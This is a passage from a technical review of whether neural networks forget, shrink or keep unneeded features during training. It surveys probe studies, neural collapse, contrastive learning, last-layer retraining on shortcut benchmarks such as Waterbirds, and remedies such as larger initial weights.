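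The final weights can depend on the random start even if decay has removed almost all of the starting weights. They are the sum of what remains of the starting weights and all the later updates, and the early updates depended on the start. A unit that happened to begin near a useful direction can end up there even if none of its original weights survive. So a decay clock of 23 rules out a large direct remnant in weights that received no gradient, but it doesn't rule out every trace of the start.

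Initialisation memory also measures the accuracy of the network's own outputs on ordinary pictures, not the accuracy of a refitted probe on shifted ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov's penalised probe did somewhat better overall when the network was trained from ordinary initial weights than from small ones, even though weight decay acted on the same timescale in both runs. If that difference isn't chance, the last layer kept some trace of the initial scale in a setting where Das and Beneventano's results suggest there should be none.

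Shah and colleagues tested whether the scale of the initial weights affects simplicity bias. They multiplied the starting weights of a network with 100 hidden units by factors from 0.1 to 10, then trained it on data with one linear coordinate and many 7-slab coordinates. At every scale, their shuffling test showed that the network relied only on the linear coordinate.

Weight decay can't explain that result either. Their default L2 penalty on such data was only 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a learning rate of 0.1 and at most 500 epochs, so the decay clock could hardly have exceeded 0.005. A much stronger penalty of 0.01 also left the bias intact.

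In another test, they mixed the weights of a random network with those of a network that already classified perfectly using the slabs, then trained the mixture on data that included the linear coordinate. When the slab network made up at most half of the mixture, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate. So a network can stop using good initial features with almost no weight decay. But these tests don't show whether the slab features had faded, because they measured only which cues the outputs depended on.

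### Runs that could separate the causes

The most direct test would restart the domino network from its saved state at epoch 64 and continue with and without weight decay. If the drop remained without decay, something else must have caused it. If it disappeared, decay would be the likely cause, but without decay the filters' weight vectors also keep growing and change direction more slowly, which could prevent the drop by slowing all further learning. Turning off decay only for the scale factors of batch normalisation would show whether channels fade through those factors, while leaving decay on the filters.

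A network without batch normalisation would give a cleaner comparison, provided that it shows the late drop at all. The three explanations make different predictions for it:

| Change after epoch 64 | If growth causes the drop | If decay causes it | If random batches cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | Drop remains | Drop disappears | Drop remains |
| Twice the weight decay | No larger drop | Drop comes sooner | Little change |
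| Batches four times as large, same learning rate and number of steps | Little change | Little change | Smaller drop |

Measuring feature sizes before rescaling would also help distinguish growth from decay, since growth enlarges the digit signal while decay shrinks the photograph signal. These runs would show what makes features fade, but finding out whether the fading features were random or learned would still require the reconstruction test described earlier.

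## Do other studies find features erased, or only made small?

Most studies that probe networks before and after training find that features the network doesn't need become harder to decode but don't disappear. The strongest evidence for complete erasure is a theorem about linear models, which applies to a loss function that acts directly on the features. What happens to a feature seems to depend mainly on whether the network needs it to produce the training labels and whether training rewards removing it.

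### Unneeded features become harder to read

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which only one property predicted the label. For example, a network might learn to classify shapes while colour and texture varied independently. After up to 90 epochs, probes could decode the trained property from the upper layers more accurately than before training, unless they could already decode it perfectly. They decoded the other two properties less accurately than before training, but still better than chance.

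For each layer, the researchers tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the probe, including no decay, and kept the best. Poorly chosen weight decay apparently explains the loss in the domino experiment, but it can't explain it here. Each probe trained for only 250 epochs, though, and very small directions can take much longer to fit, so the features could have shrunk, been partly erased, or both.

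Correlation with the label did little to keep a property readable. In further tests, one property always determined the label, and a second agreed with it in a varying share of the pictures. As this share grew, the second property generally remained as hard to read as in the untrained network, or harder. It became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only when the probability of agreement reached 0.9.

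Another experiment trained a five-layer fully connected network on inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each input held an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half held a hard cue, the XOR of two numbers. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples. When the easy cue matched the label in 80%, the network relied more on the easy cue, and probes could not reliably recover the hard one from the last hidden layer. A probe with its own hidden layer did little better, so the hard cue was probably not still there in a nonlinear form, like the product s×p in the earlier example.

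This looks like erasure, but probes couldn't read the hard cue before training either, so the network had failed to learn it rather than forgotten it. The network did forget in the opposite case, when the easy cue matched the label in only 65% of examples. It learned the easy cue first, and probes could read that cue much more accurately. Their accuracy then fell, though not to chance, as the network learned the more reliable hard cue.

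### Merged classes stay distinguishable

Neural collapse is a good test of whether small differences survive, because it pulls all the features of a class towards one point. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of dissimilar classes, such as airplanes with dogs and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, close to those of the domino run.

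Early in training, the features grouped by original class. Later they formed five tight clusters, one for each merged label, as neural collapse predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To measure how well they matched, Yang and colleagues used an algorithm to split each merged class in two without access to the original labels, then fitted a linear probe to the ten groups. The probe put more than 93% of the test images in the right original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the features had identified only the merged class, the probe would have been right about 50% of the time. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

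Differences that look negligible compared with the distances between classes can therefore hold nearly all the information about the original labels. This fits the earlier suggestion that neural collapse could hurt a penalised probe in the domino experiment but not an unpenalised one.

However, this network needed the features that survived. Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so a network can recognise the merged class only by recognising both. The features that survive in the accompanying theorem are also useful for the task. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of inputs whose centres lie at right angles to each other, with two clusters per label. After training, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar features than two from different clusters with the same label. Each cluster's centre helps predict the label, so the neurons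 come to respond more to the centres than to the noise in individual examples.

The distinctions were weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Within the superclasses, the features of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did those of crabs and lobsters, but the features of buses and trains stayed separate from those of bicycles and motorcycles. Grouping the same 100 classes at random produced much clearer subclusters. The effect also varied with the learning rate and weight decay, and it didn't appear in VGG, another standard image classifier, even on the merged CIFAR-10 classes.

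### Subclasses that a network learns and then loses

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found a much more severe loss. They studied *supervised contrastive learning*, which trains the features directly by making them similar within a class and different between classes. Their theory uses the loss

L = −2·average[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + average[(f(x)·f(x′))²]

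where f(x) is the list of features for x, x⁺ is an example of the same class and x′ is any example. The first term rewards similar features within a class, and the second keeps the features of different classes from all pointing the same way. At the minimum, all training examples of a class have identical features, so this loss gives a network a direct reason to remove differences between subclasses.

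The theory uses a linear model, f(x) = Wx + b, whose inputs contain a class signal, an independent subclass signal and noise. The class might be dog or cat, and the subclass fluffy or not fluffy. The model can make the features of all the training dogs identical in two ways. It can give the subclass signal no weight, or give it some weight and use the noise in each training example to cancel its effect. New examples have different noise, so the cancellation fails and a linear readout can tell fluffy dogs from the others. Xue and colleagues proved that solutions of the second kind exist and allow almost perfect subclass accuracy on new data.

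But these solutions need large weights. Suppose there are 5,000 training examples with a subclass signal of ±1, and each has noise of size 2 in a coordinate of its own. If the model gives the subclass signal a weight of 1, it needs a weight of size ½ on each of the 5,000 noise coordinates to cancel it. Together, these cancelling weights have a length of √5,000/2, or about 35. The solution with the smallest weights avoids such large weights. When the subclass signal averages zero, this solution gives it a weight of exactly zero. The feature is then erased, because no linear readout can predict the subclass better than chance, however large the readout's weights are.

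Xue and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can learn the subclass early in training if the subclass signal has a large enough average. Starting from small weights, the model grows exponentially fastest along one direction, much as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory, and that direction includes part of the subclass signal. In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, but the subclasses later merged. Xue and colleagues have no theorem for the merging, but they conjecture that simplicity bias leads gradient descent towards the solution with the smallest weights. They note that researchers still disagree about whether this happens in problems of this type.

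They found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 20 superclass labels. A probe's accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then dropped, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. A network trained with the supervised loss had an accuracy of 26.11% on the original classes. Each superclass contains five of these classes, so features that identified only the superclass would allow at most 20%. Some information about the original classes was therefore probably still readable. Adding an unsupervised term, which rewards features that tell individual images apart, raised the accuracy to 41.37%.

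The probe accuracy in the domino experiment also rose early and fell late. In the contrastive theory, training creates the features that later disappear, since the subclass signal has almost no weight at the start. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, report a similar sequence in image classifiers and in simulated decision tasks from neuroscience, where the networks encoded meaningful but irrelevant information early in training and later discarded it. High learning rates and small batches were important to this process. Both studies make it more plausible that the late drop in the domino experiment came from losing features the network had learned early in training, rather than its initial random ones.

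### Why one network keeps subclasses and another loses them

Yang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both used ResNet-18, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference. The losses explain part of it. An ordinary classifier's loss depends only on its outputs, so differences within a class don't increase it if the readout ignores them. The contrastive loss penalises such differences even when they don't affect the predicted class.

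The relation between subclass and label probably matters as much. Fluffiness doesn't help to distinguish dogs from cats, but being an airplane determines the merged label. The official CIFAR-100 superclasses are in between, because a feature that detects two wheels helps to identify the superclass of bicycles and motorcycles but doesn't distinguish the two. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on those superclasses also confused similar members, so the contrastive loss can't be the only reason subclass accuracy was low in the other study.

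A preference for small weights removes weights that do nothing to lower the loss, such as the weight on fluffiness, but it can't remove weights that the network needs to keep the loss low. This is why a network trained with weight decay as strong as the domino run's could still allow 93% accuracy on the original classes.

The photographs in the domino images fit neither case, because they predict the label but the network can do without them. A linear readout shows how a preference for small weights affects such a redundant signal. Suppose the digit signal has size 1, the photograph signal has size r, and the readout must output 1 when both are present. The smallest weights that do this are 1/(1 + r²) on the digit and r/(1 + r²) on the photograph. The photograph then supplies r²/(1 + r²) of the output, which is half when r = 1 but only 1% when r = 0.1. So redundancy alone doesn't make a feature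 disappear. The network favors the digit because the photograph is much harder to use, and the less the network uses the photograph, the less the gradient counteracts weight decay on that feature.

### A small feature can still be fully used

Features differ greatly in size even when a network needs all of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a fully connected network to compute two properties of its inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two largest principal components showed almost nothing of the hard one.

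The easy property also kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one. One feature can therefore outgrow another without any forgetting. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the network was trained on the hard property first, so the order of learning explained part of the difference. A property that was present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one that was present in 50%. The easy property had a head start too, because a probe could read it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

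An imbalance of this kind would hardly affect the penalised probe in the domino experiment. If we scale the total variance to 1, a property that accounts for only 1% of it has a size of 0.1. By the earlier estimate, that is about a hundred times the size at which the penalty would halve a feature's contribution. The penalty would matter only if the photograph features had become far smaller than features usually are when they are only complex or learned late.

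The simplest properties also don't always dominate. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour, the easiest property, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the slowest to learn, accounted for the most in ResNets. In the fully connected network, the hard property had a slight advantage by the end when they combined Adam with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. The domino network was a ResNet, so it would be better to measure the sizes of its digit and photograph features than to infer them from how simple the cues are.

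### How much an untrained network already scores

Any claim that training damaged a network's initial features uses an untrained network's score as the baseline, and that score depends on how the experimenter fits the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals, and fitted probes to read their positions from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. With a fixed ridge penalty, the probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained copy's figure to 66%.

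The fixed penalty hurt the untrained copy more because its features had lower variance. This bias can hide forgetting by making the network look worse before training than it was. If the useful random features of the domino network were also small, a penalised probe at epoch 0 would underestimate how much the network could forget.

Training had a larger effect on how much of the features' variance the positions accounted for, which was 2% in the untrained features and 18% in the trained ones. Much of the information about the positions was therefore available before training, but in directions with little variance.

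In some networks, training barely changes what probes can read. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that designs molecules step by step. They tested eleven chemical targets, such as size and drug-likeness. On every target, probes of an untrained network with the same architecture scored within 0.036 of probes of the trained one. For drug-likeness, the probes explained 58.6% of the variance after training and 58.1% before. These scores don't show that the original random features survived, because the architecture passes on so much information about the molecule that a different set of weights might score just as well. A S and colleagues also tested only one random initialisation.

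Other untrained networks are easier to outperform. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares a model pretrained on recordings of brain activity with three untrained copies. The pretrained model reached an AUC of 0.793 on one data set, while the copies averaged 0.691.

Training can even make a linear probe do worse than it does on random features. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes an AlexNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 80% of the labels corrupted. A linear probe did worse on this network than on an untrained AlexNet. But the probe's class directions also came from the corrupted labels. A network that has memorised a picture's wrong label may group the picture with the wrong class, which would mislead the probe even if the features still distinguished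 the true classes. A probe fitted with correct labels would better test whether the features had got worse.

### Recoverable is not the same as easy to see

A probe that is refitted to each new version of the network can find information wherever training has moved it. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, compared refitted probes with 256 fixed random directions. They used both to predict how difficult each image would be for the finished network, as measured by its loss on that image.

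In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the squared correlation between the refitted probe's prediction and this difficulty rose from 0.011 to 0.189 over training. The average squared correlation along the fixed directions barely changed, from 0.0019 to 0.0023. So information can become much more recoverable while a typical direction still carries little of it. Both measures rose in a network trained to fill in missing parts of images.

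A random direction mostly reflects the largest features in the layer. A fading feature should therefore disappear from fixed random directions well before a probe refitted without a penalty stops detecting it, which is the opposite of the classifier's pattern. Comparing the two for the photograph signal in the domino network would measure fading without depending on a penalty.

### Which kind of forgetting each study supports

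*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports more than one kind of forgetting in small networks that compress 16 inputs into 4 hidden numbers and then try to reconstruct the inputs. Further training suppresses one input, called B. In 30 networks whose first layer stayed frozen during this training, the average AUC for the reconstruction of B fell from 0.795 to 0.540. The hidden numbers had not changed, so this forgetting was purely shallow. Restoring a single bias in the output layer raised the AUC to 0.658, and restoring B's output weights as well recovered the original function exactly.

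When the first layer could also change, some information became harder to recover. The AUC of a probe built from decision trees fell from 0.904 to 0.777. Decision trees only check whether numbers exceed certain thresholds, so shrinking all the hidden numbers equally wouldn't lower the AUC. The change was therefore probably more than shrinking, but B had not vanished. In a test with a fixed amount of noise, which makes small signals harder to read, the AUC fell from 0.753 to 0.585.

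As before, "shallow" forgetting affects only the outputs, a "faded" feature is small, and a "vanished" one is beyond the reach of any readout.

| Study | What happened to the feature | Kind of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| *What shapes feature representations?*, pictures | Harder to read than before training, but above chance | Faded or partly vanished |
| *What shapes feature representations?*, XOR cue | Unreadable before training and still unreadable after it | None, because the network never learned it |
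| Yang and colleagues, merged CIFAR-10 classes | Small, but almost fully readable | Faded |
| Xue and colleagues, smallest-weight solution | No weight on the subclass signal | Vanished |
| Xue and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Learned, then mostly unreadable to a linear probe | Faded or vanished |
| Kleinman and colleagues | Encoded early, then discarded | Loss of usable information, which could be either |
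| Lampinen and colleagues | Small, but the outputs used it perfectly | None |
| A S and colleagues | About as readable as in an untrained network | None detected |
| *Hidden not Deleted*, first layer frozen | Hidden numbers unchanged | Shallow |
| *Hidden not Deleted*, first layer retrained | Harder to read, especially with noise | Faded and partly vanished |

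## What does forgetting imply for accuracy on shifted data?

Forgetting matters mainly to someone who plans to refit a network's last layer. A network that classifies domino images by the digit fails when the digits are random, whether its photograph features are intact, weakened or gone. A refitted last layer needs such features, and on common benchmarks the network has enough of them for refitting to work well. Refitting works worst when the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training, but much of that shortfall is probably due to features the network never learned rather than features it forgot.

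### When the readout stays the same

Fading makes no difference to a classifier that relies entirely on the digit. But some classifiers also give the photograph a little weight, and for them the size of the photograph's features can matter. In the earlier two-class example, the digit signal and the correct label p are each +1 or −1, and the digits are random. Suppose the photograph feature is p + e, where e is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time. The unchanged classifier adds the two features with fixed weights and takes the sign of the sum.

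| Photograph feature | Unchanged, weights 4 (digit) and 1 (photograph) | Unchanged, weights 1 and 1 | Refitted, no penalty and plenty of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 50.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| Ten times smaller, noise included | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Gone | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When the digit has a weight of 4 and the photograph has a weight of 1, the photograph outweighs a misleading digit only about one time in 740, so shrinking it makes almost no difference. With equal weights, the photograph determines the answer in half of the disagreements, and shrinking it lowers accuracy by 24 points. Shrinking a feature can therefore hurt an unchanged classifier, but only if the classifier was using that feature. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on perfectly matched dominoes weren't using the photographs, since shuffling them left the networks' AUC at 1.00.

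Kirichenko and colleagues found this kind of addition in a real network. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually predicts the answer. The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

They also trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, was 38.4%. The same network, with the same readout, reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So it was using the bird, but a misleading background outweighed it. A shift that removes the shortcut can therefore lower accuracy far less than one that makes the shortcut misleading.

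### What a new readout can recover

In last-layer retraining, the engineer freezes the network, discards its readout and fits a new one to held-out examples in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. It amounts to using a linear probe as the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, and then again after removing the rare examples that contradict the shortcut from the network's own training data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

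| Data set and shortcut | All examples: unchanged | All examples: refitted | Rare examples removed: unchanged | Rare examples removed: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photos of celebrities), gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another), negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
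| CivilComments (toxic comments), mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The refitted networks did about as well as Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on the group it does worst on. But refitting lowers accuracy where the shortcut still holds. On Waterbirds, it fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on a mix of pictures like the training set's.

These results are weaker evidence against forgetting than they appear, because all of these networks started from pretrained weights. The evidence looks strongest for Waterbirds and CivilComments, where removing the rare examples made the shortcut perfect. (On CelebA it didn't, because the network still had to tell blond women from other women.) But when Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting gave a worst-group accuracy of only 53.9%, while features from a network trained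 only on ImageNet gave 88.7%. Most of the success on Waterbirds therefore comes from features the network already had. Pretraining matters less on the much larger CelebA, where refitting a network trained from random weights gave 85.0%.

They also trained a small network from random weights on ColorMNIST, in which each of five classes of digits has its own colour, and varied how often the colour matched the class:

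| Training images with the matching colour | Unchanged, worst group | Refitted, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With no link between colour and class, ordinary training gave 94.5%. Refitting loses little until colour matches class almost perfectly, and even then it improves a classifier that gets every image in its worst group wrong. Alain and Bengio showed that random features are good at classifying digits, so an untrained network might also score 77% or more here. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the network learned the digit shapes, or whether training on a perfect shortcut improved or damaged its features.

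### Why perfect agreement makes such a difference

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how a shortcut slows the learning of the *core* cue, which always determines the label. Let q be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Suppose the network has learned to use the shortcut as well as possible, so it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of q.

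The pull of each example on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. That probability is 1 − q for the matched examples, which make up a share q of the data, and q for the mismatched ones, which make up the remaining 1 − q. The average pull towards the core cue is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Without a useful shortcut it would be ½, so the shortcut multiplies the gradient on the core cue by 4q(1 − q). This factor is 0.36 when q is 90%, 0.19 at 95%, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. The two terms in the sum are equal, so at 95% the few mismatched examples supply half of the remaining gradient.

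This explains why 99% and 100% are so different. A factor of 0.04 makes learning about 25 times slower, but long training can make up for that. Qiu and colleagues' two-layer networks eventually learned the core cue perfectly even at 99%. However, those networks saw new examples at every step, and slow learning reduced accuracy when the data were limited. At 100%, the gradient on the core cue disappears once the network has fully learned the shortcut, so the network can learn about the photograph only before then.

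How much the network learns about the core cue before the shortcut weakens the gradient depends on how much simpler the shortcut is. A simpler shortcut takes less time to learn, so it weakens the gradient sooner. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues fit this. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly, a refitted readout could tell a 7 from a 9 almost perfectly but was poor at telling cars from trucks. However, Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue slowed learning noticeably.

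The derivation assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, in a separate part of the network, while the rest still contributes almost nothing. It therefore describes a failure to learn rather than forgetting. Qiu and colleagues did see some forgetting of the shortcut. When q was about 60%, the shortcut became harder to read from the last layer as the network learned the core cue, but it stayed readable when q was high.

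### A network that needs only part of the photograph

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023), each training image combines a digit with a photograph, and the label is the class of the photograph. A 1 appears with a car or a cat, and a 2 with a dog or a truck, so the digit narrows down the label without fully determining it. The network must use the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, but it can then use the digit to tell cars from trucks.

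Du trained a ResNet-18 with settings close to those of the domino run, then tested it on every combination of digit and photograph:

| Classifier | Right class | Right broad category (vehicle or animal) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Refitted last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Network trained on the photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The unchanged network is right about half the time because the digit points to the right member of the pair half the time. Refitting the readout closes about half of the gap to the network trained on photographs. When the refitted readout puts an image in the right broad category, it picks the right member of the pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the network trained on photographs.

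So the distinction the network needed is almost fully intact, but the one the digit made redundant is only partly readable. The merged CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern, where features survived because the network needed them. Du suggests that some of the missing information may be lost in the intermediate layers. That's possible, but Du didn't probe the network before or during training, so it may never have had the information in a usable form. Some of the 70% may also come from features the network learned for telling vehicles from animals.

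### Where the gain from refitting comes from

The success of refitting does not come from a special property of the procedure. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar) reported that refitting can work surprisingly well even when the shortcut is labelled in the held-out data only for choosing between models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later helped explain why.

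Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse. If the features of the training examples collapse around the common cases, the original readout will be biased, but one fitted to new examples might not be. They found no clear collapse on the four benchmarks above, even after more than three times the usual training. This doesn't rule out collapse in the domino run, which trained a network from random weights for 256 epochs.

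They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it tended to hurt when they were worse balanced. The earlier methods that seemed not to need balanced data had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong.

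For domino images, refitting the readout on new pictures whose digits still match the labels would not help, because the new readout would rely on the digit again. The labelled examples have to come from data in which the shortcut fails.

Hill and colleagues found that a readout refitted on balanced data did about as well as a whole network trained on equally balanced data, so the imbalance had mostly affected the readout and not the features. But all of their networks were pretrained, and their most extreme ratio, 0.05, corresponds to a match of about 95% between the shortcut and the label. They didn't test a perfect shortcut, where forgetting should be worst.

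A new readout also can't separate cues that a single unit has mixed together, unless it can use other units to do so. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had coloured patches stuck to the skin. Refitting the readout raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign ones without patches from 94% to 78%.

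Le and colleagues found units that responded to the lesion, units that responded to the patch, and units that responded to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. The new readout dropped many of the patch units but kept some of the units that switched. The networks of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, used mostly separate units for the two cues. The evidence comes from maps of where each unit responds, which Le and colleagues admit may be inaccurate.

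Earlier layers may still hold information that the last layer has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted readouts to features selected from all layers of a ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a medical data set, though the second gain is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.9%. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so on these data sets the last layer seems to have lost little that a linear readout could use.

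### What to infer from a falling probe curve

Suppose we save a network at intervals during training and fit a new probe to each version, and the probes' accuracy on shifted data falls over time. From this we can predict only that a readout fitted in the same way, with the same penalty and a similar number of labels, will do worse on the later versions.

If accuracy falls for a probe with a penalty but not for one without, as in the domino experiment, a weaker penalty may be enough to recover the useful features. If it falls for both, the features have probably done more than shrink, and a weaker penalty won't be enough.

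Removing the penalty is realistic only with plenty of labels, as in the domino experiment. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 images for 2,048 features, so a readout could fit the labels perfectly in many ways. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. It raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%, whereas the penalty in the domino experiment lowered accuracy by eight points.

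Training a probe on too few labels can also make it look as if the network has forgotten features. At a fixed C, the effective strength of scikit-learn's L2 penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples. The penalty halves the contribution of features of a certain size, and cutting the domino experiment's 7,500 labels to 500 raises that size by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. This has nearly the same effect as shrinking every useful feature fourfold. Probe scores from different checkpoints are comparable only if the number of labels and the penalty stay the same.

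Small samples also make it harder to correct an imbalance. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, note that giving more weight to rare examples works best when data are plentiful, but is ineffective when a readout has enough features to separate all the examples perfectly. When labels are few, it is therefore better to collect a balanced set than to rely on weights.

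Forgetting may also reduce accuracy less than what the network never learned. In the domino experiment, mismatching 5% of the training pairs raised the probe's accuracy far more than preventing the late drop would have. If examples that break the shortcut are available before training, it is probably best to include them from the start.

A probe curve is only a rough guide to full fine-tuning, in which every layer can change. If the new data make a faded feature useful, gradient updates can enlarge it again, which can't happen when the features are frozen and only the readout is refitted. Tsoy and Konstantinov refitted only the last layer, so their experiment didn't test whether full fine-tuning can recover faded features.

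### Why the result may not carry over to large pretrained models

A pretrained model starts fine-tuning with learned features, so it hardly matters whether its random initial features survived. Pretraining data also rarely contains a single cue that predicts every answer perfectly, so other features keep receiving gradients. The domino experiment therefore gives little reason to expect longer pretraining to make a large model harder to adapt.

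Fine-tuning on a narrow data set with a perfect shortcut is a closer match, and it seems to do little damage. In Kirichenko and colleagues' table, removing the examples that contradict the shortcut lowered accuracy after refitting the readout by 3.0 points on Waterbirds and 3.6 on CivilComments. These figures are rough because the two sets of readouts used different held-out data.

One reason may be that fine-tuning decays the weights only slightly. The Waterbirds networks trained for about 15,000 steps, with the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.001. Counting momentum, the decay clock reached only about 0.15, compared with 23 in the domino run, so a weight with no gradient would keep 86% of its size. With ten times as much weight decay, it would keep 22%. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this stronger decay, accuracy after refitting fell from 92.9% to 88.0% with random changes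 to the training pictures, and from 90.9% to 90.1% without them. Most of these accuracies come from single runs, so they are at best a hint that stronger decay erases useful pretrained features.

The success of refitting doesn't show that pretrained models keep everything, either. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted one classifier's last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%. The original network's last layer evidently lacked good enough shape features, but this comparison can't show whether the network had lost them or never learned them. The language results above are also weak evidence about today's largest models, because they come from BERT-Base, which is tiny by current standards.

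## Do larger initial weights, earlier stopping or normalised features help?

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest three remedies for forgetting: training in a regime where the features hardly change, stopping earlier, and adding normalisation layers. Each can help in some circumstances, but there is little evidence that any of them works by preserving random features. The first two also tend to lower accuracy on the original task. Other methods change what the network learns. One makes networks use the photographs in domino images but increases their error on ordinary test images.

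### Larger initial weights

Larger initial weights let a network fit its labels without changing its features much. Consider a hidden unit whose input and output weights both have size A, so that it adds A² to the output for an input of size 1. To add 1 more than that, both weights must grow to √(A² + 1). If A is 0.01, they must grow about a hundredfold. If A is 10, they need to grow by only 0.5%. (The large initial output does no harm if another unit of opposite sign cancels it.)

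With initial weights as large as 10, training is in the *lazy regime*. The features stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the labels mostly by changing how it combines them. No feature can grow a hundredfold while the others stay the same size, so the growth that Tsoy and Konstantinov say causes forgetting never starts.

But a fully lazy network has little besides its random features, and those are usually poor. In the domino experiment, the refitted probe's accuracy rose quickly at the start of training, and a lazy network would miss most of that gain. The network would have to learn some new features while keeping the old ones recoverable.

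Large initial weights can severely reduce ordinary accuracy. In Das and Beneventano's slow CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy varied by 26 points with the initial scale. That spread disappeared under a standard recipe with strong weight decay, probably because training had erased the effect of the initial scale. So the effect of large initial weights seems to last only under the kind of training in which they reduce accuracy. This may be why Tsoy and Konstantinov's late drop was not clearly smaller when they used ordinary starting weights.

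Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, varied laziness in another way, by changing a factor that multiplies the network's output. With a factor of 100, the weights need to change only about a hundredth as much to fit the labels. Scaling the output also works in networks with batch normalisation, which largely cancels the effect of the starting weights' size.

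They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes to classify CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They report results against an inverse scale factor, where larger values mean the features change more. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as this factor approached 0.1 and fell sharply around 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images kept improving.

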